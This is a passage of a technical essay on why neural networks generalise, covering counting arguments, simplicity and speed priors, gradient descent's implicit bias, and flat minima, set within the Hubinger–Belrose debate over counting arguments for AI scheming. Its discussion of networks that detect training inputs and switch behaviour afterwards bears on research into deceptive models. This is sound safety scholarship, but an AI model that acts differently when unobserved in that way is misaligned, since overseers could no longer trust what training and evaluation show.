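Suppose there are 100 points, with 20 in the training data and scattered among the rest. Each value takes 8 bits, as do the line's slope and intercept. If we ignore the few bits that tell the machine which method to use, a table of all 100 values takes 800 bits. The training data fix 160 of these, so $2^{640}$ tables fit. The line takes 16 bits and leaves 784 free, so $2^{784}$ strings of the same length implement it. The tables therefore outnumber the line by $2^{640}$ to one when we count functions, but the line has $2^{144}$ times as many strings as all those tables combined.

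The line can keep its advantage when some training values are wrong. A program can use the line and list the exceptions. Each exception takes about 15 bits, seven for the position and eight for the value. This takes fewer bits than storing all 20 training values until about half of them are wrong. Such a program fits the noise exactly and still predicts well elsewhere.

According to Turner, a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had made a similar diagnosis, and Hubinger said he would have been much happier with that version. So the two sides are closer on this exercise than the published essay suggests.

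### A one-megabyte file

Another commenter made the same point by treating a neural network that can store one megabyte (8,000,000 bits) as a program file of that size.

| Program | Bits it must fix | Bits left free | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of the training data | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ |
| One-kilobyte algorithm | 8,000 | 7,992,000 | $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ |

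The algorithm has $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many variants, nearly all of which differ only in their gibberish comments. Every file has the same length, so the example doesn't require an infinite tape or programs of different sizes.

Besides comments, the free bits can be instructions that the program never uses in training but does use later. A file could contain the sensible algorithm, a test for whether the current input belongs to the training data, and nonsense to run when it doesn't. If the test takes $t$ bits, the file has $t$ fewer free bits, so there are about $2^{-t}$ times as many such files as files with the algorithm alone. With $t=100$ their number is negligible, but with $t=3$ there is about one for every eight files with the algorithm alone.

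The size of $t$ depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. Suppose there are 50,000 training photographs and the new ones come from the same source. A randomly chosen test that accepts half of all photographs will accept every training photograph with probability $2^{-50{,}000}$, so specifying one that does takes about 50,000 bits. If the training photographs all show daytime scenes and the new ones were taken at night, a short check of overall brightness is enough to tell them apart. The count therefore predicts good performance on ordinary test data but gives much less reason to expect it on inputs of an obviously different kind.

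The extra code this test requires also matters for a second parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Outside its training data, an overfitting network could compute something as simple as a constant, while a network that generalises must keep doing something complicated. A preference for simplicity would then seem to predict overfitting. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticises, replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function does not seem simple. The program must contain code that fits the training data and code that detects when to switch. Switching to a constant saves nothing unless it makes the fitting code unnecessary.

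### Whether counting adds anything to simplicity

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. A simple specification is short, so it leaves more bits that can take any value, and a larger number of complete strings contain it. He expects any sensible prior over bit strings to make the two roughly equivalent.

A critic in a related online discussion asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Counting the losing tickets in a lottery is a good guide to the odds only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. A defender of counting answered that every count needs a measure, and that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability.

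A share of $2^{N-L}$ tapes out of $2^N$ is the same number as a weight of $2^{-L}$, so the count isn't independent evidence for the weight. Counting is still useful when many programs compute one function, because it keeps us from leaving most of them out, which is the mistake in the line exercise. We can't tell from either the count or the weight whether training favours short programs.

### The choice of machine

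A program's length depends on the language. One universal machine might have a built-in instruction for multiplication, while another has to build it from additions. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every function $f$,

$$K_U(f)\le K_V(f)+c.$$

The proof uses a program for $U$ that simulates $V$. Putting this simulator in front of any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ that computes the same function. The constant is the length of the simulator, which does not depend on $f$. The same argument shows that $P_U(f)\ge2^{-c}P_V(f)$.

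The constant can be arbitrarily large. Let $g$ be a function that fits all the training data and is wrong everywhere else. Suppose a machine outputs $g$ if the first bit on its tape is 1, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to $U$. This machine is universal because it can run every program for $U$ with one extra bit. Under its prior, $g$ has a probability of at least one half, and after training $g$ is more probable than all the other functions that fit the data combined. For any fixed training set, some universal prior therefore predicts overfitting.

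Defenders of the universal prior note that the predictions from any two universal machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, if a computable process generates the observations. But real training sets are finite. In the bound for Guess and Check, each extra bit in the description of the true function adds $(\ln2)/\epsilon$ to the number of examples, or about seven for an error rate of 10%. If changing the machine lengthens that description by 10,000 bits, the bound rises by about 69,000 examples, which is more than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.

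Convergence is also harder to get from a prior that someone could use in practice. No algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly, because it would have to determine which programs ever stop. One can approximate it by cutting off each program after a fixed time. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable prediction method, there is a sequence of bits that a program can generate but the method never learns to predict. Each bit in the sequence is the one to which the method gives a lower probability, and a program can generate the sequence because the method is computable. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and then more data need not make their predictions agree.

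Hubinger's remedy is to choose the machine that comes closest to a prior that would generalise well in practice, because trained networks generalise well. This is a sensible way to build a model of training, but it assumes good generalisation, so we cannot also use the resulting count to explain why networks generalise. Belrose and Pope add that if "simple" only means "short in a language that suits likely hypotheses", our everyday sense of simplicity is no guide to which hypotheses are likely.

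### Programs that take too long

The universal prior ignores running time. A 100-bit program gets the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in a trillion years. A neural network, however, must produce its output after a fixed number of layers.

A *speed prior* penalises long computations. One simple version divides a program's weight by its number of steps, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. This hardly affects the one-megabyte example, where the algorithm would lose its advantage only if it ran $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as long as the lookup table. A strict time limit matters much more, because it can exclude the algorithm and leave the lookup table.

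A *circuit prior* instead favours functions that need few logic gates. A program can repeat an instruction a million times by using about 20 extra bits to store the number, but a circuit without loops needs a million copies of the gates. Complexity here also depends on which gates are allowed. Parity on seven inputs needs only six gates if each can test whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but it was among the most complex functions for Mingard's network of ANDs joined by ORs.

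Hubinger usually prefers priors of these kinds, with a cap on total computation. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, someone asked him why larger networks generalise better if training favours simplicity. He answered that a larger network has room for slower algorithms, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more. If so, extra size should help most on tasks whose shortest solution takes many steps, which could be tested. He also argued, more briefly, that a learner generalises exactly as well as it approximates a simplicity prior, so larger networks must approximate one better because they generalise better. This argument assumes a link between simplicity and generalisation that the critics dispute.

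### Networks as programs

Belrose's main objection is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time the programmer has already fixed, rather than searching over programs. No candidate is longer or shorter than another, so in Belrose's view the universal, speed and circuit priors are all irrelevant to gradient descent. Hubinger replied that the theory is trivially easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example.

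The one-megabyte file shows that the counting also works when size is fixed. For networks, it depends on whether they have anything like comments, and Buzaglo and colleagues' result about narrow teachers suggests that some do. In the example with 100 inputs, the student network's weights hold 404,000 bits, but copying the teacher fixes only 6,000 of them. The rest can be anything, so the student resembles a file that contains a 6,000-bit program and a lot of gibberish.

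The resemblance has limits. A universal machine needs no extra bits to ignore the rest of its tape, but the student must use some of its weights to switch off surplus units. A network of fixed depth also cannot run an arbitrary program, so a function with a short program may have no compact form in the weights.

Hubinger does not present the universal prior as a realistic model of training. He compares the mathematics to a proof checker, which catches faulty reasoning but doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. Belrose considers an obviously incorrect formal model worse than none, and Turner adds that the symbols make the underlying intuitions harder to criticise. Hubinger's defence works for the line exercise, where he only needs to show that one way of counting leaves out most of the possibilities. A claim about what real networks will learn needs evidence that those networks share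 the prior. Belrose suggests starting from the function prior of very wide networks instead. Hubinger welcomes that kind of count but warns that it is hard to draw conclusions about a network's broader behaviour from such low-level properties.

### Does a network implement one particular algorithm?

Even with a suitable prior, counting algorithms requires a way to tell which algorithm a network implements. Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. Belrose guessed, with 40 to 50% confidence, that Hubinger's position rested on three premises:

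- There is an objective and determinate fact about which algorithm a network implements.
- Such an algorithm is something like a logic circuit or a computer program, rather than a neural network.
- One can count these algorithms separately from both the networks and the functions they compute.

Belrose rejects all three.

The network with 27 settings shows why the first premise is hard to defend. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$. With both weights at 0 and $b=-1$, the sum is −1 for every input, so the output is always 0. With both weights at −1 and $b=0$, the sum depends on the inputs but never rises above 0, so the output is again always 0. If an algorithm is the sequence of operations that the hardware carries out, all 27 settings share one algorithm, since they all multiply, add and compare. If it is the shortest program with the same outputs, all 12 settings for "always 0" share one,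 and counting algorithms is the same as counting functions. Hubinger needs a standard between these two, one that ignores differences in arithmetic but keeps differences in method.

A defender could reply that the boundary may be vague without being arbitrary. Programmers agree that sorting a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours differs from sorting it by splitting and merging, even though they could argue about minor variants. If researchers independently studied the same network and wrote down nearly the same code, that would support the first premise but not yet the third, because a count also depends on how many parameter settings correspond to each algorithm.

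Part of the argument for counting programs holds even if there is no definite answer to which algorithm a network runs. How often randomly drawn parameters give a certain behaviour depends on the total of all the settings that produce it, however those settings are divided into algorithms. The division matters when someone estimates that total from the length of the code, as one might with Hubinger's measure of simplicity. Such an estimate assumes that behaviours with shorter code have more parameter settings, which is an open question.

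## The view that the training procedure decides

On the implicit-bias view, counting functions, parameter settings or programs cannot determine where training ends, because that depends on how the optimiser selects among the solutions that fit the training data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, accept that most perfect fits generalise badly, but argue that gradient descent is biased towards one that generalises well. The clearest evidence comes from linear models, where the end point of training can be calculated.

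### Two weights and one example

A linear model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose its only training example is the input (1,1) with label 2. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ fits, including (1,1), (2,0) and (1000,−998). These pairs form a line of infinite length, so there is no uniform distribution over them.

Gradient descent does not need one. The gradient of the squared error is

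$$\nabla(w_1+w_2-2)^2=2(w_1+w_2-2)\,(1,1),$$

so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at (0,0), they stay equal, and training ends at (1,1). This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the fit closest to the origin.

Now suppose that we draw both weights from standard bell curves and, like Guess and Check, keep only the pairs that fit, to within a tolerance that shrinks towards zero. The surviving pairs have the form

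$$(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)+\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\,(1,-1),$$

where $t$ again follows a standard bell curve. On the new input (1,−1), such a pair predicts $\sqrt2\,t$, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 2. Gradient descent from zero predicts exactly 0. The training example carries no information about this input, because (1,−1) is perpendicular to (1,1). Gradient descent leaves that direction at zero, while random sampling fills it with noise.

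With $d$ weights and $n$ training inputs, none of which is a combination of the others, there are $d-n$ directions that the data do not constrain. If each weight has variance $s^2$ under the prior, the random sample's prediction on a new input $x$ has variance

$$s^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2,$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ perpendicular to all the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero adds nothing in these directions. With 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, a typical new input has about 90% of its squared length in the unconstrained directions. The randomly sampled model therefore keeps about 90% of the variance that its prediction had before it saw any data.

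That noise does harm whatever the truth is. If gradient descent predicts $m$ and the right answer is $y$, the random sample's expected squared error is

$$(m-y)^2+s^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2,$$

which is gradient descent's error plus the variance. For linear regression from a zero start, then, the choice of procedure makes a difference that no fact about the true function can reverse.

The minimum-norm solution can still predict badly. If the true weights are (2,0), the correct output at (1,−1) is 2, but the minimum-norm solution gives 0. The solution also depends on the units of the inputs. If we measure the first input in units a tenth of the size, the training input becomes (10,1) and the new input becomes (10,−1). Gradient descent from zero then predicts about 1.96 instead of 0. A rule based on distance from the origin therefore depends on the choice of scale, much as a uniform measure does.

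The starting point matters too. Because every step adds the same amount to both weights, the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. From (3,0), training ends at (2.5,−0.5) and predicts 3 on the new input. If we draw the starting weights from standard bell curves, $w_1-w_2$ has a variance of 2 both before and after training. Gradient descent then gives exactly the same distribution of fits as random sampling from that prior. In this model, the two methods differ only because gradient descent starts at zero.

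### The widest margin

In classification, the effect of the starting point can fade. A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of $w\cdot x$, which doesn't change when $w$ is multiplied by a positive number, so only the direction of $w$ matters. Suppose the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some direction classifies every training example correctly. The usual loss for one example is $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the score $w\cdot x$, with its sign reversed if the correct label is negative. This loss keeps falling as $u$ increases but never reaches zero, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

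Soudry and colleagues proved that their direction nevertheless settles down. From any starting point, and with sufficiently small steps, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it becomes negligible by comparison. The vector $\hat w$ points in the *maximum-margin* direction, the one that leaves the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

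This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score $u$ contributes roughly $e^{-u}$ to the gradient, so an example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. As the scores rise, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient and eventually determine the direction of the weights.

If the only training input is (1,1), with a positive label, every weight direction within 90 degrees of (1,1) fits it. These directions form half a circle, so there is a uniform distribution over them. About 65% of them give the input (3,−1) a positive label, but gradient descent eventually gives it a positive label from every starting point, because it keeps adding multiples of (1,1) until they dominate the starting weights.

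The direction can take a long time to converge. Its error shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ for almost all data sets, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. The loss shrinks as $1/t$ and would fall about a thousandfold over the same period. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why test accuracy can keep improving long after a classifier has stopped making training errors.

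### From linear classifiers to networks

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. A ReLU network without biases is one example. Their theorem is weaker than the linear one. As *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) explains, any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the margin problem. The widest-margin solution must meet these conditions, but other solutions can too, so training may not reach the widest margin.

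There is some evidence of the effect in real networks. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Lyu and Li, who trained small image networks on MNIST and CIFAR and found that the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, kept growing during training. This agrees with the theory, but we can't infer from a growing margin how much of a network's accuracy it accounts for.

The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers is also limited to training with small steps, as *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) points out. The paper adds that no existing implicit-bias result for the logistic loss gives a bound on test error when labels are noisy.

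The bias also changes with the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, does not share gradient descent's bias. One early analysis found that Adam also maximises the ordinary margin. Later researchers objected that this result relied on a tiny constant in Adam's formula, added for numerical stability and usually negligible in practice. Processing the examples in batches can change Adam's bias again. If the training procedure decides, a theorem about plain gradient descent may not apply to a network trained with a different method.

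### Filling in a table

One could in principle compute the margin or norm of every fitting solution and rank the solutions by it. In a slightly richer model, though, which solution training selects seems to depend on the route it takes. The task is matrix completion, where the learner sees some of the entries in a table of numbers and must predict the others. Any values in the empty cells fit the data. Good predictions are possible if the table has low *rank*, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. If three entries of a two-by-two table are 1 and its rank is one, the fourth must also be 1.

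In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote the learner's table as a product of $N$ matrices, which makes it a network with $N$ layers and no nonlinear functions. Although the matrices were large enough to produce a table of any rank, gradient descent with small steps, starting near zero, tended to produce tables of low rank. When few entries of a 100-by-100 table were visible, networks with three or four layers recovered the rest much better than networks with two.

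They traced this to the *singular values*, which measure how strongly each independent pattern of rows and columns contributes to the table. A table of rank $r$ has exactly $r$ singular values above zero. During training, a singular value $\sigma$ moves at a speed proportional to

$$N\sigma^{\,2-2/N},$$

multiplied by how strongly the data pull on it. With one layer the exponent is zero, so large and small values respond alike. With two layers, a value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a value of 1 under the same pull, and with three layers about 460 times more slowly. The patterns that get going first fit the data before the others have left the neighbourhood of zero.

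An earlier conjecture was that gradient descent on such products finds the fitting table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. Arora and colleagues found that this held when many entries were visible. When few were, training ended at tables with a lower effective rank (a measure of how many singular values matter) but a larger nuclear norm than the table the conjecture predicted. They came to doubt that any single norm could describe the bias.

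*Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) reports later work in which every norm grew without limit while the effective rank fell towards its minimum. A small table shows how that can happen:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $x$ is the missing entry. The two singular values always multiply to 1, so as $x$ increases, one grows roughly in proportion to $x$ and the other shrinks towards zero. Relative to its size, the table gets closer to rank one, while every norm goes to infinity.

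Random sampling can lack this tendency. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that for certain activation functions, a randomly sampled network that fits the data to a fixed tolerance does no better than chance as its width increases. The entries of a very wide random product become independent, so knowing some gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent provably generalises in some of the same cases. This contrast is probably the best theoretical support for the view that the training procedure decides, but Alexander and colleagues also proved that random sampling improves as the number of layers grows, until it is nearly perfect for a target of rank one.

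### Large steps

So far the steps have been small, but practitioners often start with large ones. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, the distance grows. Training with $\eta=0.1$ therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20, even if the solution there fits every example, so the step size rules out some perfect fits.

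In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with various step sizes and schedules. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%. In the runs with large steps, the training loss soon stopped falling and stayed roughly level until they cut the step size. Training for longer at that level before the cut led to lower test error.

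Their explanation is that large steps make the parameters bounce between the sides of a valley, which keeps the training errors from dying away and so sustains the noise from random batches. In a simple model whose effective weights are products $u_iv_i$, the noise in $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and the noise in $v_i$ to $u_i$. This kind of noise tends to shrink the weights. For example, a number that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value. Training pushes the weights needed to fit the data back up, while the others decay towards zero, so the model ends with few active features.

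For deep networks this remains a conjecture, though Andriushchenko and colleagues observed sparser features in several of them. The related idea that large steps work by finding flat regions of the loss faces several objections. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how to measure flatness, and that full-batch gradient descent with large steps can reach flat solutions that generalise badly. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the curvature of the loss without changing the function.

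### Training without random batches

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks need the noise from random batches to generalise. They removed the noise by computing every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy on held-out images at first dropped by 20 points, but they recovered the lost accuracy in stages.

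| Training method | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler changes in step size | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still used randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images. Replacing them with a fixed set of ten altered copies per image removed the last source of randomness, and accuracy was still 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set.

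Most of the original gap was thus a failure to optimise well. Full-batch training had made only 300 updates, and it was unstable. The penalty in the last row accounts for less than two points, and it is not a neutral addition. Earlier theoretical work had found that SGD with step size $\eta$ behaves approximately as if it were minimising

$$\hat L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4|\mathcal B|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal B}\big\|\nabla\hat L_B(\theta)\big\|^2,$$

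where $\mathcal B$ is the collection of batches and $\hat L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$. The second term is large where individual batches pull hard on the parameters, even if their pulls cancel out overall. Geiping and colleagues added this term to the loss by hand. Adding it to ordinary SGD, which already has the bias, made almost no difference.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that randomness is essential, but not the claim that the procedure matters. Full-batch gradient descent has an implicit bias of its own, and Geiping and colleagues fully matched SGD only after adding a penalty to the loss that copies SGD's bias. The penalty can only act before training reaches a perfect fit, by changing which one it reaches. Wherever the loss on every example is zero, all the gradients are zero and so is the penalty, so it doesn't rank perfect fits.

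### Starting from memorised labels

The two-weight model ended at a bad fit when it started from (3,0), and the same can happen to real networks. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blacked out a random part of each copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, and then trained it on the original images with their true labels. They did not need to know the true labels to create the bad starting point.

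With plain SGD, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy whether it started from ordinary random weights or the memorised ones. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the memorised ones. On CIFAR-100, some networks lost up to 40 points of accuracy.

How far the weights moved during training helps to explain this. Plain SGD changed the parameters by about 95% of their final size when it started from random weights, but by only about 21% when it started from the memorised solution. Liu and colleagues conclude that SGD changed the bad network just enough to fit the true labels and left the rest unchanged, as gradient descent leaves $w_1-w_2$ unchanged in the linear model.

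Liu and colleagues tried three common additions to SGD: weight decay, randomly altered copies of the images, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Any one of them recovered most of the lost accuracy, and with all three the network reached 95.3% from both starting points. The linear model suggests why weight decay should help. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little in every direction at each step, including directions that the data do not constrain, so it gradually erases the starting value of $w_1-w_2$.

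Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that SGD has no general tendency to find solutions that generalise well. It is biased towards fits near its starting point, and whether those generalise well depends on where it starts. Liu and colleagues read their results as evidence that explicit regularisation explains more of networks' generalisation, and SGD less. That reading is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks generalise even without explicit regularisation.

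This also counts against one version of the volume hypothesis, in which SGD wanders among the solutions that fit the training data and spends time in each region in proportion to its volume. If good solutions take up most of that space, SGD should have left the bad region. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which SGD moves from a random starting point to a nearby solution that fits, and the sampling comes from the random start. In the linear model, this process reproduces random sampling exactly.

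## Measuring how much parameter space a solution occupies

To test the volume hypothesis, we need a way to measure parameter space. The obvious choice, ordinary volume, depends on the coordinates we use for the parameters, much as the answer to Bertrand's problem depends on how we choose the random chord.

### The same functions in other coordinates

Suppose a network has a single parameter $t$ between 0 and 1, and computes function A when $t$ is below 1/2 and function B otherwise. If $t$ is uniformly distributed, A has half the volume. Now suppose the network instead stores a parameter $s$ between 0 and 1 and computes $t=s^2$. It can still compute the same two functions, but it computes A whenever $s$ is below $\sqrt{1/2}$, so if $s$ is uniformly distributed, A has about 71% of the volume.

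The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If the old parameters are a function of the new ones, $\theta=g(\eta)$, then the volume of a region $A$ in the old coordinates is

$$\mathrm{Vol}_\theta(A)=\int_{g^{-1}(A)}\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial\eta}\right|d\eta.$$

The determinant measures how much $g$ stretches space near each point, and volume in the new coordinates omits this factor. If the determinant is constant, as when we change a parameter's units, every volume changes by the same factor and comparisons between solutions stay the same. But for $t=s^2$ the determinant is $2s$, which varies from 0 to 2. With $t=s^k$, A's share is $2^{-1/k}$, which is 93% for $k=10$ and 0.1% for $k=1/10$. By choosing $k$, we can give A any share strictly between 0 and 100%.

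Counting finitely many settings requires a similar choice. In the network with 27 settings, 12 of the 15 that fit the two training examples compute "always 0". If we forbid the bias $b=-1$, six fitting settings remain, all with $b=0$. Four of them compute "always 0", so its share falls from 12/15 to 4/6. The network can also no longer compute AND.

We could instead keep all 27 settings and make some more probable than others. "Always 0" keeps its advantage under some of these changes of measure but not all. If the weights stay uniform, it has between 6/9 and 8/9 of the probability among the fitting settings, for any distribution of the bias that allows a fit. But if both weights are almost always 1 and the bias is uniform, AND has nearly all of that probability.

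### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is a parameter setting with no lower loss nearby. It is *flat* if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and *sharp* if the loss rises quickly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. One argument is that rounding the parameters of a flat minimum raises the loss only a little, so we can write them in fewer bits.

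*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness are problematic for ReLU networks. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and two weights, and computes $b\max(0,ax)$. If the only training example is the input 1 with label 1, the squared error for positive $a$ is $(ab-1)^2$. The settings $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both fit the example exactly and compute the same function for every input, but the loss curves differently around them. Its curvature in the steepest direction is $2(a^2+b^2)$ wherever the fit is exact, which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second.

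With a step size of 0.1, the curvature at the second setting is above the limit for gradient descent, so training can end only at the first. Sharpness therefore affects where training can end, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

Volume is no better as a measure of flatness. The error stays below 0.01 when $ab$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a thin strip along the curve $b=1/a$. The part of the strip from $a=1$ to $a=10$ has an area of $0.2\ln10$, or about 0.46, and every further tenfold stretch adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, unless all the weights in a layer are zero. All these minima are therefore equally flat if flatness is measured by the volume of the whole connected region of low loss.

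Measuring only a small region around each parameter setting keeps the volume finite, but the result depends on which of the settings that compute the same function we choose. Multiplying the $n_1$ weights of the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the $n_2$ weights of the second by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged, but maps a small region of low loss to one whose volume is $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$ times as large. With 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, $n_1$ is 100,000 and $n_2$ is 10,000, so rescaling by $\alpha = 1.1$ multiplies the volume by about $10^{3{,}700}$.

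Other changes of coordinates can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper relative to the rest. Some are ordinary practice, such as *weight normalisation*, which stores a group of weights as a length and a direction. Dinh and colleagues accept that the flatter minima found in experiments have tended to generalise better, but they object that such a correlation means nothing until someone specifies the parameter space.

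Even with the coordinates fixed, flatness does not guarantee that a solution will generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with various designs and data. In some cases they proved that flat solutions generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions failed on new inputs, and so did training methods that look for flat solutions. In the most puzzling cases, some of the flattest solutions failed but the methods still generalised, so something besides flatness must have led them to solutions that work on new inputs.

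### Weighting by the starting distribution

One fix is to measure a region by the probability that the network's random starting parameters fall inside it, as the function prior does. Unlike uniform volume, this probability stays the same when we change coordinates, provided we transform the distribution along with the parameters. If $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, then $s=\sqrt t$ has density $2s$, and the probability that $s$ is below about 0.71 is one half, the same as the probability that $t$ is below 0.5.

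A probability measure also rules out infinite volumes, because the total probability is 1. If both weights in $b\max(0,ax)$ are drawn from standard bell curves, the strip where the error is below 0.01 has a probability of about 1.3%, and values of $a$ above 10 contribute almost nothing to it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, adopted this measure because they kept finding regions of infinite ordinary volume. For instance, several pixels in their images of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights on those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behaviour.

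The repair ties the measure to a choice that the programmer has already made, but it gives the probability that training *starts* in a region, and we want the probability that it ends there. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of low training loss, one with good generalisation and one with bad. Let $\mu_0$ be the starting probability of a region, and let $\bar f$ be the average factor by which training has raised the probability density inside it. Then

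$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\ln\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}.$$

Before training, $\bar f$ is 1 everywhere and the last term is zero. In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the last term is still zero at the end of training for regions with equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose think that version is probably false for real networks. They propose a weaker version, in which the volume term is larger than the last term.

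They doubt that volume predicts where training ends within a bowl-shaped region of the loss, so they apply the hypothesis to the choice between bowls instead. In a bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in another, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the starting points by a factor of $e^{-t}$ in the first direction and $e^{-10t}$ in the second. At $t=1$ the distribution is about 8,100 times wider in the first direction than in the second. If training sampled settings according to their starting probability and their loss, as a Bayesian learner does, the ratio would be at most about 3.

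The last term in the formula also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. In the two-weight model from the discussion of gradient descent, $w_1+w_2=2$ fits the single training example. Suppose we store the first weight as $w_1=3u$ and choose the distribution of $u$ so that $w_1$ has the same starting distribution as before. The functions and their starting probabilities are then unchanged. But the slope with respect to $u$ is three times as steep, and each change in $u$ moves $w_1$ three times as far, so $w_1$ moves nine times as fast as $w_2$. From (0, 0), training ends at (1.8, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), and the model predicts 1.6 on the new input (1, −1) instead of 0. If both weights start from standard bell curves, the average prediction also shifts from 0 to 1.6.

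### How fast the volume shrinks

Another approach gives up on volume itself and asks how quickly it shrinks as we demand a lower loss. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, shows that this rate depends much less on coordinates. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\varepsilon$,

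$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. Here "loss" means the expected loss over the distribution that generates the data, not the loss on a particular training set.

Three losses show how this works. Each has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, which run from −1 to 1, and a solution at (0, 0).

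| Loss | Settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ | Area | Exponent $\lambda$ | Area at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2$ | A disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.000003 |
| $x^2$ | A strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 0.004 |
| $(xy)^2$ | A cross along both axes | $4\sqrt\varepsilon+2\sqrt\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2, with $m=2$ | 0.032 |

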